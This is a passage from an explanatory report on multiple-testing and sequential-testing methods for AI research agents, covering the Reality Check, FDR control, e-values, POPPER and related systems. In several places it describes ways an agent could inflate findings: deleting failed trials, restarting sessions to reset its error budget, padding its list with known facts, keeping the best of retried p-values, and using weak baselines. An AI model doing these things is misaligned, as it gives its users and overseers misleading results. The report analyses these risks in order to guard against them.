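In the original 90 years, the best rule easily survives the Reality Check correction. It bought when the Dow rose above its five-day average and sold when it fell below. An investor who adopted it at the end of 1986 would have earned 2.8% a year over the next decade, with a p-value of 0.32. The best rule of that decade, picked in hindsight, earned 14.4% from six trades, but the Reality Check shows that the best of 7,846 rules could easily do that well by chance. For futures rules judged by Sharpe ratio, the correction raises the best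 rule's p-value from below 0.002 to 0.987.

Sullivan and colleagues consider three explanations for why a rule with such strong evidence stopped working. The later decade may have been unusual, although leaving out 1987, the year of the October crash, does not change the result. The full set of rules that investors had tried may have been larger than 7,846. Finally, the rule may have worked until cheaper computing and trading let others exploit the pattern, an explanation that Sullivan and colleagues think fits the facts well.

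Another of their results suggests that some of the profit was never available. The backtest assumed that an investor could see the closing price and trade at that same price. When they delayed every trade by one day, the best rule's return over the full century fell from 17.2% to 7.8%. That return was still significant, but the best Sharpe ratio no longer was (p = 0.26). The Reality Check corrects for luck in choosing among candidates, but not for flaws in the backtest that inflate the candidates' results.

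Leaving out trading costs is a common flaw of this type. In *Profitability of simple technical trading rules of Chinese stock exchange indexes*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) applied the Reality Check to 48 rules on the Shanghai and Shenzhen markets. The best rule beat buying and holding the index before trading costs, but the advantage disappeared once they included those costs. Chen and colleagues found the same with Hansen's test on Chinese index futures, using prices 15 to 60 seconds apart. An agent can therefore run the Reality Check correctly on a backtest that omits costs and get a significant result for a rule that would not make money in practice.

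### The look-elsewhere effect in physics

Particle physicists face the same problem when they scan a range of masses for an unknown particle. A new particle would show up as a bump, an excess of collisions at one mass. Physicists call the chance of a bump that large at that mass its local significance, and the chance of one anywhere in the range its global significance. The difference between the two is called the look-elsewhere effect.

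In December 2015 the teams behind ATLAS and CMS, two detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, both reported more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass near 750 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). ATLAS put the local significance at 3.6 standard deviations, meaning that chance would produce an excess that large at one chosen mass about once in 6,300 attempts. The global significance, which accounts for scanning the whole mass range, was 2.0 standard deviations, or about once in 44. Scanning the range therefore made a chance excess of that size roughly 140 times more likely. CMS had a weaker excess of 2.6 standard deviations locally and 1.2 globally.

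To calculate global significance, physicists can simulate many datasets that contain only known processes, scan each one as they scanned the real data, and record the largest bump in each. The global p-value is the share of simulations with a bump at least as large as the real one. Economists make the same comparison in the Reality Check, but they have to resample the one history they have, whereas physicists can simulate because they have a good model of what the data look like without a new particle.

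Many theorists took the bump seriously and wrote hundreds of papers about what the particle might be, partly because two detectors had seen it at about the same mass. If you take the ATLAS mass as given, the CMS excess doesn't need a large look-elsewhere correction, because CMS was then checking only one mass. In August 2016 both teams presented roughly four times as much new data, and the bump was gone.

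Even a global significance depends on which searches the physicists count. The ATLAS figure covered one scan of photon pairs, but the collider's teams run hundreds of searches, and a fluctuation that occurs once in 44 scans will turn up regularly among them. Partly for this reason, physicists by convention claim a discovery only at five standard deviations, about one chance in 3.5 million.

### What the tests need from an agent

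All of these tests need every candidate's results, including those the agent abandoned, but agents tend to save the winning strategy's returns and overwrite the rest. The Reality Check resamples each candidate's day-by-day performance, so a count of the trials is not enough. The deflated Sharpe ratio, a shortcut from finance, needs only the number of trials and the spread of their scores, though critics object that even the number is often unknown.

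A gap in the record can change the result substantially. If the agent in the invented example had deleted rules B and D, only A and C would remain, and the p-value would return to 0.1. Sullivan and colleagues point out that missing rules distort the result only if their returns are largely unrelated to those of the rules in the set. Omitting the 51-day version of a 50-day rule does little harm, but omitting a failed strategy of a completely different kind makes the best remaining rule look better than it is.

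With White's method, a complete record of a search takes little storage. The analyst fixes the artificial histories at the start and stores one running maximum for the real data and one for each artificial history, which makes 501 numbers for 500 histories. When a new candidate arrives, a program scores it on the real data and every artificial history, updates any maximum it exceeds, and can then discard its daily returns. The p-value drops when a candidate sets a clear new record and otherwise rises slowly. In one period that Sullivan and colleagues studied, the best early rule's p-value rose from 0.01 to 0.097 as they added the first 500 rules, until a better rule brought it back below 0.002. A second team could continue the same search from those 501 numbers, the benchmark and the random seed, without learning which models the first team had tried. A developer could build this into an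 agent's backtesting tool so that the agent cannot leave out a trial.

But even a complete record is not enough if earlier results guided the search, because the Reality Check, like a Bonferroni correction, assumes a fixed list of candidates. The index of 20 noise variables from the first section would easily pass a Reality Check on its 21 recorded trials, because the best of 21 noise candidates is seldom 3.6 standard errors from zero. The correct list contains all of the roughly one million indexes the agent might have built. When all 20 variables are noise, the best of those indexes is on average about 3.6 standard errors from zero, so the fair p-value is about 0.5.

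In that example you can write down the full list because the agent followed a simple rule. An agent that reads its results and decides in free text what to try next leaves no such list. One way around this is to repeat the entire search on data with no effect, as the physicists do. You would scramble the data to break any real relationship, start a fresh agent with the same instructions, record its best result, and do this several hundred times. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 500 repeats would cost $840. The method assumes the agent searches scrambled data the same way as real data, which could fail if the agent recognises a well-known dataset or notices that the numbers make no sense.

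## How can false discoveries be limited when hypotheses keep arriving?

The Romano-Wolf method, like a Bonferroni correction, limits the chance of even one false positive. That standard suits an investor about to put money behind a few strategies, but a biologist who asks an agent to screen 1,000 genes for leads can accept a few wrong entries if most of the list is right.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 hypotheses are true, with equally strong effects that a test has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual threshold of 0.05. The agent then finds 40 real effects and about 48 false ones (5% of 950), so more than half of its findings are wrong. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.00005 and removes almost all of the false findings, but it also misses about 45 of the 50 real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the standard method for limiting the FDR, would find about 14 of the real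 effects at a 5% limit and, on average, less than one false one.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg published their procedure in 1995. For $n$ p-values and an FDR limit $\alpha$, it has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $\alpha/n$, the second smallest with $2\alpha/n$, and the $i$-th smallest with $i\alpha/n$.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit. Report that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

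In an invented example, an agent tests six hypotheses and gets p-values of 0.012, 0.30, 0.007, 0.035, 0.001 and 0.040, in that order. With an FDR limit of 5%, the sorted list looks like this.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0250 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.0333 | No |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.0417 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.300 | 0.0500 | No |

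The last p-value within its limit is at rank 5, so the procedure reports five discoveries, including 0.035, which exceeds its own limit. Six true null hypotheses would produce on average about $6 \times 0.04 = 0.24$ p-values at or below 0.04 by chance, which is less than 5% of the five found there. A Bonferroni correction would report two discoveries.

The limit applies to the average share of false discoveries over many searches, so a single list can contain a larger share. If none of the hypotheses is true, every discovery is false, and a 5% limit means that at most 5% of searches produce any discoveries.

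The procedure needs the complete list of p-values because every limit depends on $n$. Suppose the agent tests a seventh hypothesis and gets a p-value of 0.60. The limits at ranks 4 and 5 fall to 0.0286 and 0.0357, so 0.035 and 0.040 no longer qualify. The agent has to withdraw two discoveries because an unrelated test failed, and by then it may have built its next experiments on them. It might also stop after six tests because five discoveries look impressive, but the guarantee assumes that the number of tests did not depend on the results.

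Some agents can list all their hypotheses before any test starts. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compare a language model before and after a change such as extra training. They sort prompts into groups, and an AI model reads both versions' answers to some prompts in each group and writes one hypothesis about how they differ. Once all the hypotheses are written, another AI model tests each one on the remaining prompts, without knowing which version wrote which answer, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selects the discoveries. When the change was training on another model's reasoning, about 108 of 135 hypotheses passed on one set of prompts. An agent that learns from each result before proposing the next hypothesis cannot list them all in advance.

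### A budget that discoveries refill

Online methods decide on each hypothesis as it arrives, using only information from earlier tests. A simple one sets a threshold of 0.025 for the first test and halves it for each later test. The thresholds never sum to more than 0.05, so the family-wise error rate stays below 5%, but by the tenth test the threshold is under 0.00005.

In 2008 Foster and Stine proposed alpha-investing, in which discoveries replenish the testing budget. The agent starts with a budget of 0.05. A test at threshold $a$ reduces the budget by $a/(1-a)$ if it finds nothing, and a discovery adds 0.05. Four failed tests at a threshold of 0.01 leave about 0.0096, and a discovery on the fifth brings the budget back to almost 0.06. The increase is justified because an FDR limit of 5% allows one false discovery in every twenty, so each new discovery allows another 0.05 false discoveries.

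Alpha-investing, as first published, controls only a relative of the FDR, the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries. Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, proposed two methods for controlling the FDR itself. The first, LOND (levels based on number of discoveries), sets the threshold for test $i$ at

$$\alpha_i=\beta_i\,\bigl(D(i-1)+1\bigr),$$

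where $D(i-1)$ is the number of discoveries before test $i$. The $\beta_i$ are numbers that the analyst fixes in advance and that add up to the FDR limit. One convenient choice is $\beta_i = 0.05/(i(i+1))$, which adds up to exactly 0.05 however many tests follow.

The other method, LORD (levels based on recent discovery), uses the same $\beta_i$ but restarts the sequence after each discovery. The table shows both methods applied to the six p-values, this time in the order the agent produced them.

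| Test | p-value | $\beta_i$ | Earlier discoveries | LOND threshold | LORD threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.0250 | 0 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.0083 | 1 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 | No |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.0042 | 1 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.0025 | 2 | 0.0075 | 0.0250 | No |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.0017 | 2 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.0012 | 3 | 0.0048 | 0.0250 | No |

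LOND and LORD both find three of the five results that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure reported, and no later test can overturn them. The third test passes under LOND only because the first discovery doubled that test's threshold from 0.0042 to 0.0083. By the sixth test, LORD's threshold is about five times LOND's, so LORD suits real effects that come in clusters. Later versions of LORD use somewhat lower thresholds than those in this column, because the proof in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) requires the starting budget plus the refund to stay within the FDR limit.

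*SAFFRON* (2018) introduced a method of the same name that wastes less of the budget when many of the tested effects are real. When there is no effect, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of these p-values are above 0.5, while p-values for real effects rarely are. The number of p-values above 0.5 therefore indicates how many of the tested effects are not real, and SAFFRON counts only the tests with p-values above 0.5 against the budget. One form of alpha-investing is a special case of SAFFRON.

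*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) compared these methods on 172,328 tests of how disabling particular genes affects mice. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, applied to the full list at once, reported 12,907 effects. SAFFRON reported 14,268, an improved LORD 8,517, and a budget without refunds only 795. Nobody knows which effects are real, so the counts show how permissive each method is but not how accurate.

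Refunds help less in a short search. The same review applied the methods to a prostate cancer trial that compared seven treatments with standard care. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and SAFFRON each found two effective treatments, while the improved LORD found none.

A long run of failures can also shrink the budget until only an extremely strong result would pass, so the order of the tests matters. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* simulated many studies of one public dataset. Alpha-investing yielded an average of 0.48 discoveries when the tests ran in random order and 3.54 when earlier findings informed the order. An agent should therefore start with its most plausible hypotheses. A system like AutoDiscovery, which favours surprising hypotheses, is likely to use up its budget early.

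### When later hypotheses depend on earlier results

To prove that LOND works, suppose the agent makes a false discovery at test $i$. The final list then has at least $D(i-1)+1$ entries, so this mistake makes up at most $1/(D(i-1)+1)$ of it. The probability of the mistake is at most the threshold, $\beta_i(D(i-1)+1)$. Multiplying these two bounds shows that test $i$ adds at most $\beta_i$ to the expected share of false discoveries, and the $\beta_i$ sum to 5%.

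The step about probability holds only if, given the earlier results, each test of a true null hypothesis rejects it no more often than the test's threshold allows. The agent can choose its next hypothesis based on everything it has seen, as long as it tests it on data that played no part in the choice. The index of 20 noise variables from the first section breaks this rule because the agent built and tested it on the same data. On fresh data, the index would pass no more often than the threshold allows.

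A milder problem arises when each p-value is valid but some depend on each other, for example because the tests share a control group. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still works under some forms of positive dependence. For other kinds of dependence, the analyst can divide its limits by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 tests. Javanmard and Montanari proved that a similar adjustment works for LOND. On a dataset of 12,600 genes from 102 men, about half with prostate cancer, the adjusted Benjamini-Hochberg procedure found 459 genes linked to the disease, and the adjusted LOND found 203 of those 459. The adjustment does not fix the noise index, because its p-value is not valid.

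*Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) shows that both methods keep their guarantee when tests close together in the sequence are positively dependent. In simulations that Robertson and colleagues describe, with a mixture of positive and negative correlations, LORD stayed within its limit, but SAFFRON exceeded its limit by more as the number of tests rose from 100 to 1,000. Newer methods, including e-LOND (a version of LOND) and those in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026), replace p-values with e-values, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis holds.

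### Building the budget into the agent's tools

An agent responsible for applying LORD may forget to, or may skip it when a result looks good. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, takes that decision away from the agent. The agent proposes hypotheses and writes the experimental code, but a separate program runs the statistical test, calculates the LORD threshold and updates the budget in one operation. The program has no function that tests a hypothesis without updating the budget.

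Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, and averaged the results over 100 runs. A fixed threshold of 0.05 detected 64% of the real effects, but 41% of its findings were false. LORD detected 29% of the real effects, and 1.1% of its findings were false, well under the 5% limit. Per run, the fixed threshold produced roughly 128 real findings and 90 false ones, while LORD produced roughly 58 real findings and less than one false one.

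The simulation supplied valid p-values, but a real agent may not. In a case study, the system tried five ways to improve a program that classifies wines. A common test that reuses overlapping parts of the data gave three of them p-values below 0.0001, and all three passed LORD. A valid test on separate data gave p-values between 0.125 and 1, and none passed. When Sargsyan ran the flawed test on simulated results with no real difference, it reported a difference 37% of the time. The budget worked correctly with both tests, but it cannot detect that a p-value is wrong.

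To keep the tests fair while the agent learns from its results, the program assigns each hypothesis its own portion of held-out data before the search begins. The portions shrink as the number of hypotheses grows, so 100 hypotheses would each get 1% of the held-out data. Sargsyan repeated the experiment on a larger dataset, with about 720 held-out examples per hypothesis. The system then found all three real improvements and reported neither of the two changes that made no difference. The agent could still make an improvement look real by comparing it with a deliberately weak baseline, and this design would not detect that.

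*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) applies FDR control to a search for patterns in how AI models behave. One model proposes a pattern, for example that the target model writes longer recipes for a certain dish in French than in English, and then questions the target to check. Since nobody has a list of a model's true behaviours, the researchers estimated the FDR by trying to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries.

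The researchers first tried five existing methods in which the searching model decides what counts as a discovery. Their false discovery rates (FDRs) ranged from about 40% to nearly 100%. The researchers then had each method use half its queries to find patterns and the other half to test them, and selected discoveries with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values. This lowered the FDR to around the 10% target but lost 36% of the true discoveries.

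Part of the loss came from having to fix a maximum number of hypotheses in advance, because every unused slot makes the test stricter. The team's own method, DISCO, adjusts to the number of hypotheses the search actually tested. In return, the agent sees only a rough grade for the evidence so far when it picks its next hypothesis, and not the target's answers. DISCO also stops testing a hypothesis after three rounds, or sooner if the evidence becomes very strong. The researchers also ran a variant in which the agent sees the answers but has to meet a stricter standard.

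The table compares DISCO with the existing method that performs best on average, an investigator agent that keeps a research log. It also includes a simpler method that tests each hypothesis strictly on its own, without correcting for the number of hypotheses.

| Method | True discoveries, text tasks | True discoveries, image tasks | Estimated FDR, text tasks | Estimated FDR, image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
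| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 3.5 | 27% | 53% |
| Investigator agent with FDR control | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2% | 10% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 | below 1% | 1% |
| Strict test of each hypothesis | 7.9 | 5.9 | 1% | 1% |

The last row complicates the case for FDR control, since the strict test did about as well as DISCO without guaranteeing FDR control. It exceeded the FDR limit only in a synthetic search where real patterns were rare. In the tasks with real models, most of the improvement seems to have come from testing every hypothesis on new queries. Madras and colleagues could do that because they could query a model as many times as their budget allowed. A search through past share prices or an old survey can't collect fresh data in this way.

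### What counts as one family?

All of these methods limit errors within a family, the set of tests that share one error budget, and someone has to decide which tests belong to it. If the agent counts only the tests it ran, the count depends on the data. Gunsilius and colleagues had agents reanalyse a well-known study of the minimum wage. One agent counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Across 200 runs on data with no effect, the count varied from 12 to 1,252. A valid family would have to include every analysis that the agent might have reported on some other version of the data. The researchers found 129 such analyses, and a Bonferroni correction for just 38 would raise 0.027 to 1.

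Restarting the agent is an easier way to escape the correction, because the new session gets a new budget. Suppose a user has an agent search pure noise with an FDR limit of 5%. Each session has up to a 5% chance of reporting something, and after 14 sessions there can be a 50% chance that at least one has. If the user keeps only the sessions that report something, every finding they keep will be false, even though each session stayed within its limit.

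*Simultaneous inference* (2008) shows that if separate analyses each control their FDR at a given level, the combined results do too, so splitting tests into families does not always do harm. The argument applies to large families and assumes the researcher reports all of them. According to *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (2011), the protection weakens when researchers use the same data to choose which families to report, as the user with 14 sessions does.

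*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) measured the effect of resetting the error budget by simulating an AI system that returned for regulatory approval 24 times. On each return, the system had a 30% chance of being unacceptable, with a failure rate at the legal limit. The simulation compared three ways of handling the budget.

| Error budget | Share of acceptable versions approved | Sequences with at least one false approval |
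|---|---|---|
| Reset to 5% at each return | 94% | 23% |
| Halved at each return | 21% | 1% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% |

Alpha-investing produced a false approval in more sequences than any other method because it limits the share of approvals that are wrong, rather than the chance of any false approval. That share stayed under 3%. A regulator who cannot accept a single false approval would need a different method.

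A budget with refunds also gives the agent an incentive to pad its list. Suppose an agent using alpha-investing first tests 20 facts it already knows to be true. It collects 20 refunds of 0.05, so its budget reaches 1.05, enough to test the next hypothesis at a threshold of 0.51. If that hypothesis is false, the agent will still report it about half the time. The FDR of the whole list stays low because the 20 known facts dilute the error, but readers care about the new finding. Robertson and colleagues call this piggybacking, and describe a variant that gives old discoveries less and less weight.

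People can avoid some of these problems by fixing the family of hypotheses before the search. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) does this for an agent that practises tasks in different rooms and edits itself overnight. The paper's test plan covers edits the agent has not yet made and limits the chance of any error across the whole plan to 10.2%. Such a plan works when people know roughly what the agent will change, but it is much harder to write for an open-ended search.

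Alternatively, the budget could be tied to the dataset, so that a restarted agent or a new user continues with whatever is left. The system would have to store the budget where the agent cannot reset it. But one person's failed tests would then make the next person's threshold stricter. Robertson and colleagues expect resistance in companies, where a product team may not accept a threshold that depends on other teams' experiments.

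## Can an agent keep collecting evidence until it is convinced?

A false discovery budget accounts for how many hypotheses an agent tests, but not for when each test ends. An agent that gets a p-value of 0.08 can often collect more data and test again. If it stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, it will report an effect far more than 5% of the time when none exists.

Suppose an agent runs an experiment on a website change that does nothing, and after each new batch of users it calculates a p-value from all the data so far. With one batch, the chance of a significant result (p < 0.05) is 5%. The chance of at least one significant result is about 14% with five equal batches, 19% with ten and 37% with 100. Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that if data collection can go on forever, the usual tests are certain to give a significant result eventually.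 Statisticians call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The problem isn't visible in the final report because the last test looks like an ordinary test on all the data.

Even a correctly calculated p-value depends on when the experimenter planned to stop. Ramdas and Wang give the example of a coin that lands heads, heads, tails and then heads five times in a row. If the plan was to flip it eight times, the p-value for a bias towards heads is 0.035. If the plan was to flip until five heads came up in a row, the same flips give 0.078. An agent that decides its next step as it goes may never have had a stopping plan, in which case nobody can say which p-value is right.

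### Evidence as winnings from a bet

E-values don't depend on the stopping plan. An e-value is the amount of money you would have after betting one dollar against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if it were true. One such bet on the coin multiplies your money by 1.5 for heads and by 0.5 for tails. You neither gain nor lose on average if the coin is fair, but your money tends to grow if it favours heads strongly enough.

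| Flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Heads | Heads | Tails | Heads | Heads | Heads | Heads | Heads |
| Money after the flip | $1.50 | $2.25 | $1.13 | $1.69 | $2.53 | $3.80 | $5.70 | $8.54 |

The e-value after eight flips is about 8.5 under either stopping plan. To keep the false positive rate at or below 5%, the agent should reject the null hypothesis only when the e-value reaches 20. If 100 people each bet a dollar against a true null hypothesis, on average they end up with at most $100 between them, so on average no more than five of them can have $20 or more.

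This limit still holds if everyone quits the moment they reach $20, because no quitting strategy makes a fair game profitable on average. The chance that the e-value ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, no matter how long the experiment runs or how often the agent checks. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes this property, called anytime validity, as a principled solution to p-hacking.

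This flexibility makes the test stricter. Dividing 1 by an e-value gives a valid p-value, so an e-value of 8.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.12, which is weaker evidence than either p-value for the same flips. But the agent can stop early when the evidence is strong. Ramdas and Wang simulated a test that distinguishes a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time. A conventional test needs 280 flips to keep the rates of false positives and false negatives at 5%. A sequential test, which stops when the e-value reaches 20 or falls to 0.05, needed about 140 flips on average and made no more errors.

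### Combining several experiments

Most statistical software reports p-values, but a simple formula converts a p-value into an e-value:

$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average of $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ is exactly 1. This formula converts a p-value of 0.05 to only about 2.2, and a single test needs a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20.

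E-values from successive experiments can be multiplied, because the winnings from one bet become the stake for the next. Suppose an agent runs three experiments on separate data and gets p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06. These convert to e-values of 5, 2.5 and about 2, whose product is about 25, above the threshold of 20. This result is valid even if the agent decided to run the third experiment after seeing the first two. Fisher's method, the classic way to combine independent p-values, gives a combined p-value of 0.0016, which is much stronger than the 0.04 that corresponds to an e-value of 25. But Fisher's method assumes that the agent planned exactly three experiments from the start.

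The product is valid only if each new e-value would average at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given everything the agent has already seen. Running the same test twice on the same data violates this condition. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and counting it twice gives 25. Any p-value below 0.25 converts to an e-value above 1, so when there is no effect, an agent that keeps repeating the test can push the product past 20 a quarter of the time. The average is valid even when e-values depend on each other in unknown ways, but it grows much more slowly than the product and is only about 3.2 in the three-experiment example.

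### POPPER

POPPER, a system from Stanford and Harvard, applies this method to hypotheses written in plain language. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientists should try to refute hypotheses instead of confirming them. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe how the system works:

1. A design agent reads the hypothesis, the results of earlier tests, and the names and descriptions of the available data tables. It does not see the data. It proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and a way to test it, then criticises and revises its proposal.
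2. Another language model scores how relevant the test is to the main hypothesis and rejects tests that score too low.
3. An execution agent writes and runs code on the data and returns a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into a running total.
5. If the total passes the threshold, the system declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed maximum.

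Huang and colleagues allowed a 10% false positive rate, so the threshold was 10 instead of 20. One hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The first test gave a p-value of 1, which cut the total to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088 and raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth gave 0.00047, for a reported total of 30.78. The three p-values alone give about 61, so the system may have counted the failed test as a p-value of 1, which would halve the total. That is a cautious choice, and the total passes the threshold either way.

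The researchers tested POPPER on two collections of hypotheses. DiscoveryBench has 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, including sociology, economics and biology. The other collection contains hypotheses that particular genes regulate one of two immune proteins, interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma, and uses 22 tables with about 85 million records. Its true hypotheses come from laboratory experiments that switched genes on or off. To measure false positives, the researchers shuffled the columns of the data so that no real relationships remained. POPPER could run up to three tests per hypothesis on DiscoveryBench and five on the gene hypotheses.

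| Method | False positives: DiscoveryBench | False positives: interleukin-2 | False positives: interferon-gamma | True hypotheses validated: DiscoveryBench | True hypotheses validated: interleukin-2 | True hypotheses validated: interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10% | 8% | 9% | 64% | 58% | 59% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31% | 26% | 17% | 74% | 80% | 65% |
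| POPPER without the relevance check | 13% | 34% | 30% | 61% | 90% | 72% |
| A general coding agent | 8% | 0% | 0% | 38% | 1% | 2% |

The relevance check mattered about as much as the e-values on the gene questions. The choice of language model mattered even more. These results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false positive rate was 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on the interleukin-2 questions. The statistical procedure was the same, so Haiku must have supplied tests or p-values that did not meet the procedure's requirements.

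Huang and colleagues also gave interleukin-2 questions to nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians. POPPER's error rate and power were similar to theirs, and it finished about ten times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The comparison is better evidence of POPPER's speed than of equal accuracy because it covered only 18 hypotheses, nine true and nine false. One extra mistake on the false ones would change an error rate by 11 percentage points.

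### What POPPER's guarantee assumes

The 10% limit holds only if every effect the agent tests for would be absent if the main hypothesis were false. The second ZAP70 test seems to fail this condition. It checked whether ZAP70 is active in the same tissues as genes related to interleukin-2, but genes active in immune cells often rise and fall together, whether or not one regulates the other. Shuffled data contain no such links, so POPPER's false positive rate on real data may be higher than the table suggests. Three of the researchers rated 77% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly relevant, compared with about 85% for the automatic checker.

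Each p-value must also be valid given the data the agent has already used. Hiding the data from the design agent helps, but the language model may have been trained on papers about the same public datasets. It could then propose tests that those papers show will succeed. Checks on shuffled data also miss this problem, because what the model learned about the real data does not help it on shuffled data.

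Retries are another weak point because the execution agent sees its output as it works and can revise a test after seeing the result. POPPER lets the agent try again when its code fails, which is harmless if the code crashed before producing a result. But if the agent runs two independent versions of each test and keeps the smaller p-value, each e-value averages 1.33 instead of 1 when there is no effect. Over five tests the product averages up to 4.2, and the guaranteed limit on false positives rises from 10% to 42%. Huang and colleagues found no p-hacking in 128 runs that reached the wrong conclusion, although another language model did most of the classification.

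The most common problem in those runs, at 36%, was misinterpreting a p-value. In one false positive, the system was meant to test whether genetic variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked at how variants affect the gene's activity in neutrophils, a type of immune cell that may not produce interleukin-2 at all. Fa and Culjak use this case to show the limits of POPPER, which only reanalyses existing databases rather than running new experiments. Newer agents make similar mistakes. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which introduces 425 hypothesis-testing tasks based on real scientific data, includes an example in which a leading agent recognised signs that linear regression was unsuitable but used it anyway and reached the wrong conclusion.

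### When every discovery changes the search

Anytime validity keeps a test of one hypothesis valid under repeated checks, but it doesn't correct for testing many hypotheses. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) makes this point about particle physics, where physicists can watch the evidence at one mass grow for as long as they like but must still correct for looking at many masses. Huang and colleagues give the same warning about running POPPER on many hypotheses.

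*Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2023) introduced e-LOND, which limits the FDR across a stream of e-values. It uses LOND's thresholds, $\alpha_i=\beta_i(D+1)$ after $D$ discoveries, and the agent reports a discovery on test $i$ when the e-value $E_i$ is at least $1/\alpha_i$. With the same $\beta_i$ as in the LOND example, a discovery on the first test requires an e-value of at least 40. On the tenth test, it requires at least 2,200 if the agent has made no discoveries so far, or 440 if it has made four.

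Unlike LOND, e-LOND works for any dependence between the tests without adjusting its thresholds. The proof follows LOND's but replaces the probability of a mistake with $\alpha_iE_i$, which is at least 1 whenever the e-value passes. The number of earlier discoveries then cancels before any averaging, so it does not matter how those discoveries depend on $E_i$. In simulations of 1,000 hypotheses with overlapping data, e-LOND made more true discoveries than the version of LOND that allows for any dependence.

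Each e-value still has to be valid on its own, so e-LOND cannot correct for an agent that builds and tests a hypothesis on the same data, as with the index of 20 noise variables.

*Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) applies e-LOND to agents that improve a model step by step. Each adopted version becomes the starting point for later ones, so a false improvement misdirects the rest of the search. The agent can design each candidate however it likes, using a small set of scouting data. The method freezes the candidate before opening the data that will decide whether to adopt it. The candidate must beat the current model by a set margin in every test environment chosen in advance, for example on both clean and noisy images. The method calculates an e-value for each environment and compares the smallest with e-LOND's threshold. If the agent changes the candidate after seeing the deciding data,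 the changed version counts as a new candidate and needs fresh data.

In simulated searches where no candidate was a real improvement, Guo tested each one with a valid e-value but did not correct for the number of candidates. By step 500, 99.9% of the searches had adopted at least one false improvement.

Another simulation shows why the candidate must be frozen before the agent sees the data used to judge it. A useless candidate frozen in this way passed a threshold of 20 in 0.052% of trials. When the agent used the same data to pick the best of 64 variants and to judge it, the rate rose to 3.8%, about 73 times as high. When it picked the best variant in the same way but judged it on fresh data, the rate was 0.063%. Even 3.8% is below the 5% that a threshold of 20 allows, because the test was much stricter than necessary. But the error rate grew roughly in proportion to the number of variants,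 so a large enough search would exceed the limit.

The method also rejects many real improvements. This table shows a simulated 20-step search in which candidates had to improve results in two environments.

| Rule for adopting a candidate | FDR | Real improvements adopted | Final score in the second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-LOND, first environment only | 62% | 46% | 0.489 |
| Average gain in both environments | 3% | 87% | 0.705 |
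| E-LOND, both environments, fixed amount of data | 0% | 19% | 0.641 |
| Evidence-Gated Research | 0% | 25% | 0.657 |

Testing in only one environment led to mostly false adoptions, even though e-LOND was working correctly, because the test measured improvement in that environment rather than improvement in general. Simply comparing averages gave the best final model, although that method has no guarantee against false adoptions. A few false adoptions did little harm in such a short search, but they could do more in a long search with few real improvements. Some of the lost power comes from e-LOND itself. In a 500-step simulation where 5% of candidates were real improvements, e-LOND adopted 62% of them and a version of LORD for e-values adopted 89%, both with hardly any false adoptions. None of Guo's experiments used language-model agents.

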